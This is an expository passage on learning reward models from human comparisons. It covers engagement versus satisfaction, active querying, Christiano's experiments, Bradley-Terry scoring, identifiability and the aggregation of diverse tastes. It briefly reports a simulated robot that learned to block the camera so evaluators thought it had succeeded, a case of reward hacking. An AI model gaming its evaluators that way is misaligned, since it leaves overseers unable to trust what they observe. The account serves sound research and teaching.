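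Xing's other data come from 25 people who made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the correct answers. Some participants were six times as sensitive to the difference as others. On average, participants took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times could therefore help a developer distinguish strong preferences from weak ones, which is impossible from a single choice alone. However, judging angles is very different from judging essays, and a slow response might mean a true tie or a difference that is hard to find.

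Developers can sometimes make differences between items easier for evaluators to see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which made evaluators think it was succeeding. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

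### What people do and what they want

People sometimes watch things they are not glad to have watched, so viewing time is an imperfect sign of what they like. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how it can mislead even a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side moves on to the next one with probability p, regardless of what the reflective side wants. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. Once her reflective side loses interest, she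 stays only as long as her impulsive side keeps going, and she loses W on every further item.

If a visit is worth making at all, the average number of items she views is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and her average net benefit is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term of each formula covers the time while she is interested, and the second covers the time after. The reflective side anticipates this and stays away if S would be negative. The platform sees T but not S. The table gives the results for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

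| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| above 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, its users would stay longer and longer until they suddenly quit. Visits would also reach 14 items if the platform left p at 0 and instead raised q to about 0.93 by making content that stays interesting for longer. The user's benefit would then be 14 rather than 6, but the platform could not tell from visit length alone which change it had made.

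Moreish content can benefit the user in the model. Suppose items that are harder to stop watching are also more enjoyable, with v = 2 + 0.4p. The user's benefit then rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. Visit length keeps growing until p reaches about 0.93, where the benefit is zero.

The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, and it can't show how often the two sides conflict. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for such a conflict on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted actions such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for two minutes.

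In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each participant then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

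The algorithm's tweets did only 0.06 standard deviations better on that question, and its political tweets did 0.18 worse than the recent ones. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with recent tweets.

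Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by the answers to the question and took the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Considered answers therefore have biases too. The researchers could choose from only those twenty or so tweets, about half of them picked by the algorithm, and their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

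Developers of a reward model need to check behavioural data against some answers to direct questions. The melody program's developer could record how long each person listens, and ask a few of them afterwards whether they were glad they had listened. If the two measures disagree for one style of melody, listening time is a poor guide for that style, however much data the developer has.

### Which items to show

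A thousand melodies make 499,500 pairs, far more than anyone will listen to. The simplest approach is to choose pairs at random. This takes no computation and covers everything the generator produces, but it wastes many questions on pairs where the reward model could already have predicted the answer.

Active querying means choosing the questions whose answers should improve the reward model most. One approach, in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), favours pairs with nearly equal scores, because their order is the most ambiguous. Another uses an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on different samples of the same reactions. The developer asks people about the pairs that the models rank differently, since the answer will contradict some of their rankings.

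Expected information gain makes the goal exact. It is the mutual information between the person's answer, A, and the reward model that is actually right, θ:

I(A; θ) = H(A) − H(A | θ),

where H(A) is the current uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and H(A | θ) is the average uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which reward model was right.

Suppose two reward models seem equally likely to be right. For one pair of melodies, both predict a 50% chance that the listener will prefer the first. Her answer gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about which model is right, because both models predict it equally well. For a second pair, one model predicts 90% and the other 10%. The average prediction is again 50%, but her answer now gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Choosing pairs whose average scores are nearly tied would treat these two pairs as equally useful, while the ensemble method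 correctly picks the second.

The reward model may learn a lot from an answer about two terrible melodies, but this is of little use if the generator has stopped writing melodies like them. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore propose directing queries at the differences in reward that matter most for improving the generator. Xing adds that choosing pairs well cannot make up for annotators who don't notice the difference between the two items.

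### Christiano's experiments with robots and games

Riad Akrour and colleagues built this kind of questioning into a complete cycle in 2012 and again in 2014, when they called it "programming by feedback". The program shows a user two behaviours, and the user picks the better one. The program then updates its estimate of what the user wants, searches for behaviours that should score well, and shows those to the user next. The user doesn't have to write a reward function or demonstrate the task.

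In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) followed the same approach on a much larger scale. They write that Akrour and colleagues had worked on small problems, with rewards that were simple combinations of hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the generator and the reward model, and tested them on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the program, which included blacking out the score on the game screens.

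Three processes ran at the same time. The generator practised and changed its behaviour to earn more predicted reward. A second process cut the practice into clips and sent pairs to a person. A third fitted the reward model to all the answers so far, or to the most recent 3,000 for the games.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person saw two at a time and used the arrow keys to choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discarded the "can't tell" answers. Most of the people were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the robot or player had got into its situation. Before judging a game, they played it for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per pair on average.

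Akrour and colleagues had asked people about whole behaviours. Christiano and colleagues asked about clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. Single frames would have required many more comparisons than clips for the same result. When the clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was going on.

| Task | Comparisons by people |
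| --- | --- |
| Each of the eight robot tasks | 700 |
| Each of the seven Atari games | 5,500 |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 |
| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | about 1,300 |

With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The games were harder. The program improved at most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert with human answers, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people's answers worked better than standard training on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the score counts only cars overtaken.

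The last three tasks in the table had no existing reward, and the researchers did the judging themselves. The backflips took less than an hour of human time, during which the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI reports that writing a reward for backflips by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

To choose which pairs of clips to show people, the program trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, and kept those on which the three predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues tested this method by repeating the experiments with random pairs, replacing the people with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Random pairs worked better on some tasks. They call their method a crude approximation and say that the choice should ideally depend on how valuable each answer would be.

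In a second test, which had a clearer result, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training rather than throughout it, and performance was poor. The early clips came from a generator that had learned almost nothing, so the reward model learned only part of the task and had no data on later behaviour. In Pong, the generator sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback while the generator is learning.

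### How much the timing and the choice of questions save

Later work supports that conclusion for language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares several schedules. In the offline schedule, people compare only answers from the original generator. In the periodic schedule, the developer retrains both the generator and the preference model after each large batch of comparisons, then collects the next batch using the new generator. In the online schedule, the developer updates both models slightly after every 64 comparisons.

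The best method tested was online and also selected which answers to compare. For each prompt, the generator wrote sixteen answers, and the method used an ensemble of reward estimates to pick two. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline training on 200,000. The periodic schedule collected 25,600 comparisons before its first update, more than the best method needed to match offline training.

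This tenfold saving is the largest in the recent literature, but no people took part in the experiment. A larger model, itself trained on human reactions, supplied the comparisons and judged the final results. The saving also reflects the combined effects of the schedule, the choice of questions and a change to the training rule that stopped the online method from collapsing. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but they extrapolated that figure because they had only 200,000 training prompts.

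Online training may account for much of the benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) always used an online schedule and changed only how the program chose its pairs. The researchers trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, again using models as judges. Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round. They suggest that answers from the current generator are already so informative that choosing among them at random works well.

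The one exception they found was Gemma-2B, one of the smallest models. When it trained on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general tests fell by about 10 percentage points on average with two of the judges. Active selection mostly prevented this.

Oh and colleagues' result doesn't rule out other ways of choosing comparisons, because they tested only one. Their method picked prompts on which the generator was uncertain, then pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, which is the opposite of asking about near-ties. They also trained the generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, which Asghari and colleagues had found uncompetitive. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) found that choosing questions by the reward model's uncertainty did give more accurate reward models when questions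 were scarce, but it too used a stand-in for human annotators.

Organising people is much harder than querying a model. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract for human comparisons, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers data weekly for six weeks. Developers often have to book annotators weeks ahead and throw away much of the early data, so most can collect data only periodically. Meta, for example, collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. The contractors in Christiano's experiments worked at uneven rates, so there were too many comparisons from some stages of training and too few from others.

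### Fatigue

Interactive evolution has the most demanding schedule because a person has to look at every item in every round. If each picture takes t seconds, a session with N pictures per round and G rounds takes N × G × t seconds. At four seconds per picture, a user can look at 900 pictures in an hour. That is 45 rounds of 20 pictures or 22 rounds of 40, but only 9 rounds of 100, and the user couldn't finish even one round of 1,000. To reach the 10 to 40 generations that Sims's images often needed within an hour, the user needs to keep the rounds small.

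Fatigue also makes each reaction less informative. If tiredness lowers the accuracy of a user's picks from 80% to 60%, each pick provides 0.03 bits instead of 0.28, so it takes nearly ten picks from a tired user to match one from a rested user. Extending the session is therefore a poor way to get more data, and adding a second user helps only if the two have similar tastes.

A reward model lets a program learn from more items than people can rate. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's practice. The program asked most often at the start, when the reward model had had the least training, and halved its rate of questions each time the amount of practice roughly doubled. The researchers estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, so asking fewer questions would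 have saved little money. It would save more when each question requires a doctor to read two pages of medical advice.

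## Turning comparisons into a score

When a listener picks the fourth melody over the ninth, the developer records her choice, but reinforcement learning requires a number for each melody. To turn choices into numbers, the developer has to make an assumption about how a person's liking for two items affects which one she picks, and the usual one is nearly a century old.

### Noisy judgement

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, dealt with experiments in which one person compares many things two at a time and may not call a tie. Thurstone, an American psychologist, supposed that the same thing makes a slightly different impression each time. A melody has an average impression, s, and on any one hearing the actual impression falls somewhat above or below it, following a bell curve. The listener picks whichever melody makes the stronger impression at that moment. She will therefore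 sometimes pick the one she usually likes less, and she will do so more often when the averages are close. His law is

s₁ − s₂ = x √(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the spreads of the two impressions, and ρ is the correlation between their fluctuations. The quantity x is the share of comparisons that the first item wins, converted to a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50% and 0.84 for 80%.

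Nobody can measure all those spreads and correlations from choices alone, so researchers usually work with a simplified version that Thurstone called Case V. It assumes equal spreads and uncorrelated fluctuations, which makes the square root the same for every pair, so it can serve as the unit of the scale. Case V needs repeated comparisons of the same pair. According to documentation from the Personality Project, a psychology site, one person can judge the pair many times, or many people can judge it once each if they behave like random copies of each other. Developers of reward models mostly rely on the second method, even though people's tastes differ.

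In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model that uses the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is easier to calculate with than the bell curve. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two items, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap for a given probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

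Suppose melody A beats melody B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B beats melody C in 7 of 10. The gaps in score are ln(8/2) ≈ 1.39 and ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, so A's score is about 2.23 above C's. The model predicts that A beats C about 90% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. Case V predicts 91% from the same data, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

### Fitting the scores

A real dataset has thousands of items and inconsistent annotators, so the developer can't work out the gaps one pair at a time. Instead, an algorithm looks for the scores that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the loss, which for each comparison is

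−ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. If the model scored the two items equally, the loss is 0.69. If it scored the winner 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scored the loser 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. At each step, the algorithm raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite result. That probability is 50%, 12% and 88% in these three cases, so surprising choices change the scores most.

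An update to a chess player's Elo rating is one step of the same training, as Truong, Haupt and Koyejo (2025) explain in their textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. A player gains many more points for beating a much stronger opponent than for beating a beginner.

Statisticians call this method logistic regression, the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a set of inputs. The developer makes a table with a column for each melody and a row for each comparison. Each row has a 1 in the first melody's column, a −1 in the second's and zeros elsewhere, and the outcome is whether the first melody won. The regression's coefficients are the melodies' scores.

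The method fails for a melody that wins every comparison. If A had beaten B all 10 times, widening the gap between their scores would always make the data more probable, so no finite gap would fit best. Developers avoid this by stopping training early or penalizing large scores.

### When the choices conflict

Suppose people now compare A with C, and A wins only 6 times in 10 instead of the predicted 9. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results, because odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B at 4 to 1 and B beats C at 7 to 3, then A should beat C at about 9.3 to 1, but the observed odds are 1.5 to 1. The algorithm therefore finds a compromise between the three results, shown in the table. The last column shows what happens if people compare A with C 100 times instead of 10 and A again wins 60%.

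| Pair | People's choices | Fitted model, 10 comparisons of each pair | Fitted model, 100 comparisons of A and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 80% | 67% | 61% |
| B over C | 70% | 57% | 51% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% | 62% |

With 10 comparisons of each pair, the gaps shrink from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.85 to 0.28. The order of the melodies stays the same, and the model is wrong by 13 percentage points on every pair. It still matches each melody's total number of wins (14 for A, 9 for B and 7 for C), as the best fit always does when each item has its own score.

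In the last column, the model treats B and C as almost equal, although the comparisons between B and C haven't changed. The extra data on A and C outweighs them. A developer who asks about some kinds of pairs more often than others can therefore change the scores without anybody changing their mind.

A conflict of this size may be due to chance. Even if people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with 10 comparisons of each pair we would see a conflict at least this large about one time in eight. If the same percentages came from 100 comparisons of each pair, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

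Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the assumption fails, minimising the loss gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to people's real choice probabilities. They measure closeness by KL divergence, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. More data therefore brings the scores closer to those of this model, but does not remove the model's own errors.

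They checked this with artificial preferences that deliberately broke the Bradley-Terry rule. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores, relative to the best compromise, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the same amount of data when the preferences obeyed the rule.

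Pukdee and colleagues also show that the rule is sure to hold if the winning and losing items come about independently of each other. A developer could arrange this by having one program write good answers and another write bad ones, then pairing them at random. When this condition holds, the right score for an item is the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to turn up as a winner than as a loser. Edits violate the condition, because a user who rewrites the last line of a poem produces a winner that depends heavily on the loser. The rule may still fit edits, as it can fit ordinary comparisons that violate the condition, but the developer loses the guarantee.

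Picks from a larger set raise a different problem. In discussing the Bradley-Terry model, Truong and colleagues focus on an assumption that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between two items don't depend on what else is available. Suppose a listener likes a waltz and a march equally, and the program also offers her a near copy of the waltz. She may well pick the march half the time and each waltz a quarter of the time. If the developer turns each pick into comparisons with the items she passed over, the march beats the original waltz 2 to 1, although she likes them equally. Image generators often produce several similar pictures for one request, so this could easily affect data collected from them.

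### How developers build the scorer

A table of separate scores is useless for a melody that nobody has compared. Developers instead fit a function that computes the score from the item itself, so that choices about some items affect the scores of others. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start with the simplest version, a weighted sum

r = η₁φ₁ + η₂φ₂ + … ,

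in which each φ is a measured feature of the item and each η is its weight. A comparison then depends only on how the features of the two items differ, and fitting the weights is again logistic regression, with differences between features as the inputs.

For text, the features usually come from a pretrained language model, which turns a request and an answer into a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next fragment of text with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training on comparisons can then adjust the whole network or only part of it.

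Pretraining helps because the features already represent much of what an answer means. Two polite refusals worded differently get similar features, so training on a comparison that involves one also changes the other's score.

Pukdee and colleagues' experiments with real data show how accurate a reward model can be when trained on a small number of comparisons. They kept the pretrained part of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed and fitted only the final weighted sum, using 10,000 comparisons from one of four datasets for each model. The resulting reward models ordered between 74% and 82% of test pairs correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds because another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test, and Meta had already trained the Instruct version of Llama on human preferences, so its features reflect more than ordinary pretraining.

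Hand-picked features can still help. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They then added four measurements of each answer: its length, whether it was a refusal, its toxicity, and its similarity in meaning to the request. All ten models improved. The length adds no information that isn't already in the text, but supplying it means the network doesn't have to learn to count. A toxicity score can add outside information if it comes from a classifier trained on other people's labels.

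Some newer reward models write out a judgement before they give a score. The developer gives a language model the request and one or two answers, sometimes with a list of criteria, and the model writes an assessment that ends with a number or a choice between the two answers. The developer can train the model on human comparisons by rewarding assessments that end with the same choice the annotator made. This approach suits answers that need checking, because the model can work through a calculation or compare a claim with a source before scoring. But it takes much more computation than a scalar model, which reads each answer once. A model that reasons first may write hundreds of words about each answer, and a training run can need millions of scores. The developer can inspect the written assessment, although it doesn't necessarily describe what produced the score.

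### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited data would leave some facts about the scores unknown. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of people's choices identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of comparisons would be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. This standard is reasonable because some differences between reward functions don't affect what a generator learns.

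The zero of the scale is usually arbitrary. If the developer adds 5 to every score, the gaps between scores stay the same, and so do the predictions. When people only compare answers to the same request, the developer can even add a different number for each request without changing the predictions. So if a poem scores 3 and a recipe written for a different request scores 2, people wouldn't necessarily like the poem more, and they might not like it at all. A developer who wants to discard every item below a fixed score therefore needs some absolute ratings to choose that score.

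Gaps in the data are more serious. Suppose listeners compare major melodies with each other and minor melodies with each other, but never compare a major melody with a minor one. If each melody has its own score, the developer can add any number to all the minor melodies' scores without making any recorded choice less probable. A function that computes scores from features will still rank major melodies against minor ones, but that ranking will depend on the features and the training method. So will the scores of any new style that the generator develops after people have stopped reacting.

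Pukdee and colleagues measure this weakness with a quantity they call connectivity. Take two scoring functions, f and g, and compare how much they disagree on pairs in the training data with how much they disagree on the items that the developer cares about. Connectivity is the smallest value of

(average squared disagreement on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g on the items of interest)

for any two functions that the reward model could learn. If it is close to zero, two functions exist that fit the choices almost equally well but give very different scores where it matters. In the example with major and minor melodies it is exactly zero. Their upper bound on the error in the learned gaps is proportional to 1 divided by the connectivity.

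The margin is the average gap between scores. It was calculated for the four datasets in the Llama experiment, using test pairs from UltraFeedback, which covers a wide range of requests.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Test pairs ordered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

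HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, and the reward models trained on them did worst on general requests. Connectivity doesn't fully explain the results, because PKU-SafeRLHF had lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but slightly better accuracy. UltraFeedback came first partly because its larger gaps make pairs easier to order. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the calculation needs no new human judgements, so a developer could use it as a warning sign.

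The third problem arises when features always occur together. Suppose every slow melody in the data is in a minor key and every fast one is in a major key, and the slow minor ones win with a gap of 2. The developer can give both points to slowness, both to the minor key, or one to each. These weights fit the data equally well, but they score a fast minor melody 0, 2 or 1 points above a fast major one. Which combination training produces depends on the starting point and any penalty on large weights. A few comparisons between fast minor and fast major melodies would fix this, but more of the original kind wouldn't help, however many the developer added. In text, careful answers are often long, so the developer needs comparisons in which the shorter answer is the more careful one.

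### Liking and error

A Bradley-Terry model assumes that people tend to pick what they like, but their choices alone can't confirm this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her behaviour, π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so more data could not help.

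A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Suppose a listener always picks the melody in a minor key. She may like minor keys and pick what she likes, hate them and pick what she hates, or not care about music and pick them out of habit. If a developer reversed the sign of every score in the Bradley-Terry formula and also assumed that people pick the item with the lower score, every choice would have the same probability as before. But a generator trained on the new scores would produce the melodies that people like least.

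The possible harm is large when measured by regret, the difference between the best achievable result and the actual one. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever a system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. The person's behaviour rules out no reward function, so that one could be correct.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. They show that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation of it can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just carries out her behaviour. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake. A program that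 describes her behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce either explanation. It also takes very little code to turn the right explanation into its opposite, by reversing both what she wants and how she acts on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the details of human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include that difference.

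One objection to the conjecture is that if a person's behaviour does come from wants and biases, a reasonable explanation may be the shortest way to reproduce it, even if that explanation is very complex. The absurd explanations contain the whole behaviour, so they would then be no shorter. Reasoning like the conjecture's also seems to count against simplicity in physics, since a physicist could explain every event by putting the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

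Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, but two accounts of a person can predict the same behaviour and still disagree about what she wants, and then it matters a great deal which one a machine acts on. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction between describing people to predict them and describing them to satisfy their preferences. The objection leaves it uncertain whether simplicity favours the absurd explanations. It is much weaker against the reversed explanation, which is nearly as simple as the right one even if the critics are correct.

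Armstrong and Mindermann say that learning preferences requires normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. They don't conclude that this makes the task hopeless, and they say people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Researchers in several fields have tried to supply such assumptions.

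Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for two kinds of mistake in their model, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which makes people overvalue immediate rewards. They inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements around a simple grid. A few actions often fitted several explanations, and the model produced a range of explanations similar to that given by human judges. This approach works if the researcher has chosen the right mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks and still misses the deadline. Her mistake was misjudging how long the paper would take, but a program that allows only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys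 writing all night.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases from data. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks, and either that people are close to optimal or that the researcher knows what people want in some of the tasks. In tests with simulated people, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But their method needed a neural network to imitate the person's planning, and the network's inaccuracy reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it.

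Even perfectly rational behaviour leaves some rewards unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how economists and machine learning researchers handle this. A person who faces 10 situations with 3 possible actions in each has 30 unknown rewards, but her behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each situation add up to 1. Researchers have to add 10 restrictions, for instance by setting the reward of one action in each situation to zero. Sometimes they already know the reward and can learn about the person's beliefs instead. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, so one group of researchers used their serves to estimate how the players thought each type of serve affected their chances. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential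 Discounting* (2024) adds that the problem is worse for people who discount the future hyperbolically, as many seem to do. Their behaviour doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to determine what would be best for them.

How much these worries matter for reward models depends on the kind of reaction. A listener choosing between two short melodies has little to plan and few chances to go wrong, so it's reasonable to assume that she usually picks the one she likes better. The assumption is much weaker for viewing time, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive users showed. It is also weak for comparisons of long answers if tired annotators habitually pick the longer one. In both cases the developer needs separate evidence about the mistakes, such as answers that experts have checked slowly.

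### Testing a reward model

The most common test measures how often the reward model agrees with annotators on held-out data, meaning comparisons not used in training. Guessing scores 50%, and even a perfect reward model scores below 100%, because it disagrees with annotators whenever they pick the wrong item. If annotators agree with each other 60% of the time, a perfect model would score about 72%, by the earlier calculation.

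Oprea and Bâra's results on HH-RLHF are in this region. They report ROC-AUC, which measures how well scores separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. All ten models stayed below 0.74 when they used only the text, and the best reached 0.84 with the four added measurements. Better agreement could mean that the model judges quality better, or that it has learned the annotators' habits, such as favouring a certain length. Held-out comparisons from the same annotators can't show which is true, because they reflect the same habits.

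Agreement also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. To test calibration, which depends on those gaps, the developer collects all the pairs on which the model gave one item about an 80% chance of winning, and checks whether people picked that item about 80% of the time. In the earlier example with the conflicting choices, the fitted model ordered all three melodies correctly but predicted that people would pick A over C 73% of the time, when the true figure was 60%. If a model is overconfident on all kinds of pairs, the developer can correct it by dividing every score by the same number. That won't help if the model is overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others, as in the melody example.

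Benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same items. RewardBench 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, covers areas including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. For most of its questions, the reward model has to score one good answer higher than each of three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. This is harder than judging pairs, because a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would get 73% of such questions right if its errors were independent, and one that orders 80% correctly would get 51%. RewardBench 2 reports that reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

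None of these tests directly measures how well a generator will do when it trains on the scores. Choosing the best of several answers is close to what a benchmark measures, and RewardBench 2 reports that its results predicted performance on that task well. It found that benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, because a reward model with a high score could still train a generator badly if the two came from different base models.

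Good ordering may not be enough, partly because the spread of the scores also matters. Suppose two reward models put every melody in the same order, so they do equally well on any test of ordering. The first gives the generator's melodies scores between 0 and 3, and the second gives them scores between 0 and 0.03. If the developer trains a generator with a KL penalty of strength 1, the best melody's odds against the worst rise 20-fold with the first model and by 3% with the second. Pukdee and colleagues cite recent findings that scores with a high variance are better for training a language model. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the second model, but not a model that separates good melodies from awful ones and gives almost equal scores to all the good ones.

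The items in the test matter too, because held-out pairs usually come from the same generator as the training pairs, and reinforcement learning changes the generator, sometimes towards items that the reward model scores too highly. Reviewing earlier research, Oprea and Bâra conclude that high agreement on familiar data does not guarantee good results in training. The most direct test is to train a generator with the reward model and ask people to compare its new items with its old ones. This takes a full training run and a new round of human reactions for each reward model, so developers use the quicker tests to decide which ones to try.

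## Whose liking the score represents

A reward model gives each melody one score, even when the reactions come from thousands of people with different tastes. Suppose 60% of a program's listeners like melody A best, then B, then C, while the other 40% like B best, then C, then A. Nobody misclicks, and the developer asks about each pair equally often without recording who answered.

| Melody | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
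| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A would win a majority vote against either of the others, but the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score. It predicts that people will pick B over A 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. A generator trained on these scores would learn to write more melodies like B.

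This happens because the best fit matches each melody's total wins, as before, and a higher score means a higher predicted total. The scores must therefore rank the melodies by average win rate.

### A vote that nobody called

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this result in general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a reaction but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. With unlimited, balanced data, a score fitted to pooled comparisons ranks items by their Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. If 100 listeners vote, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. Dividing by 200, the most a melody could get, gives the win rates in the table.

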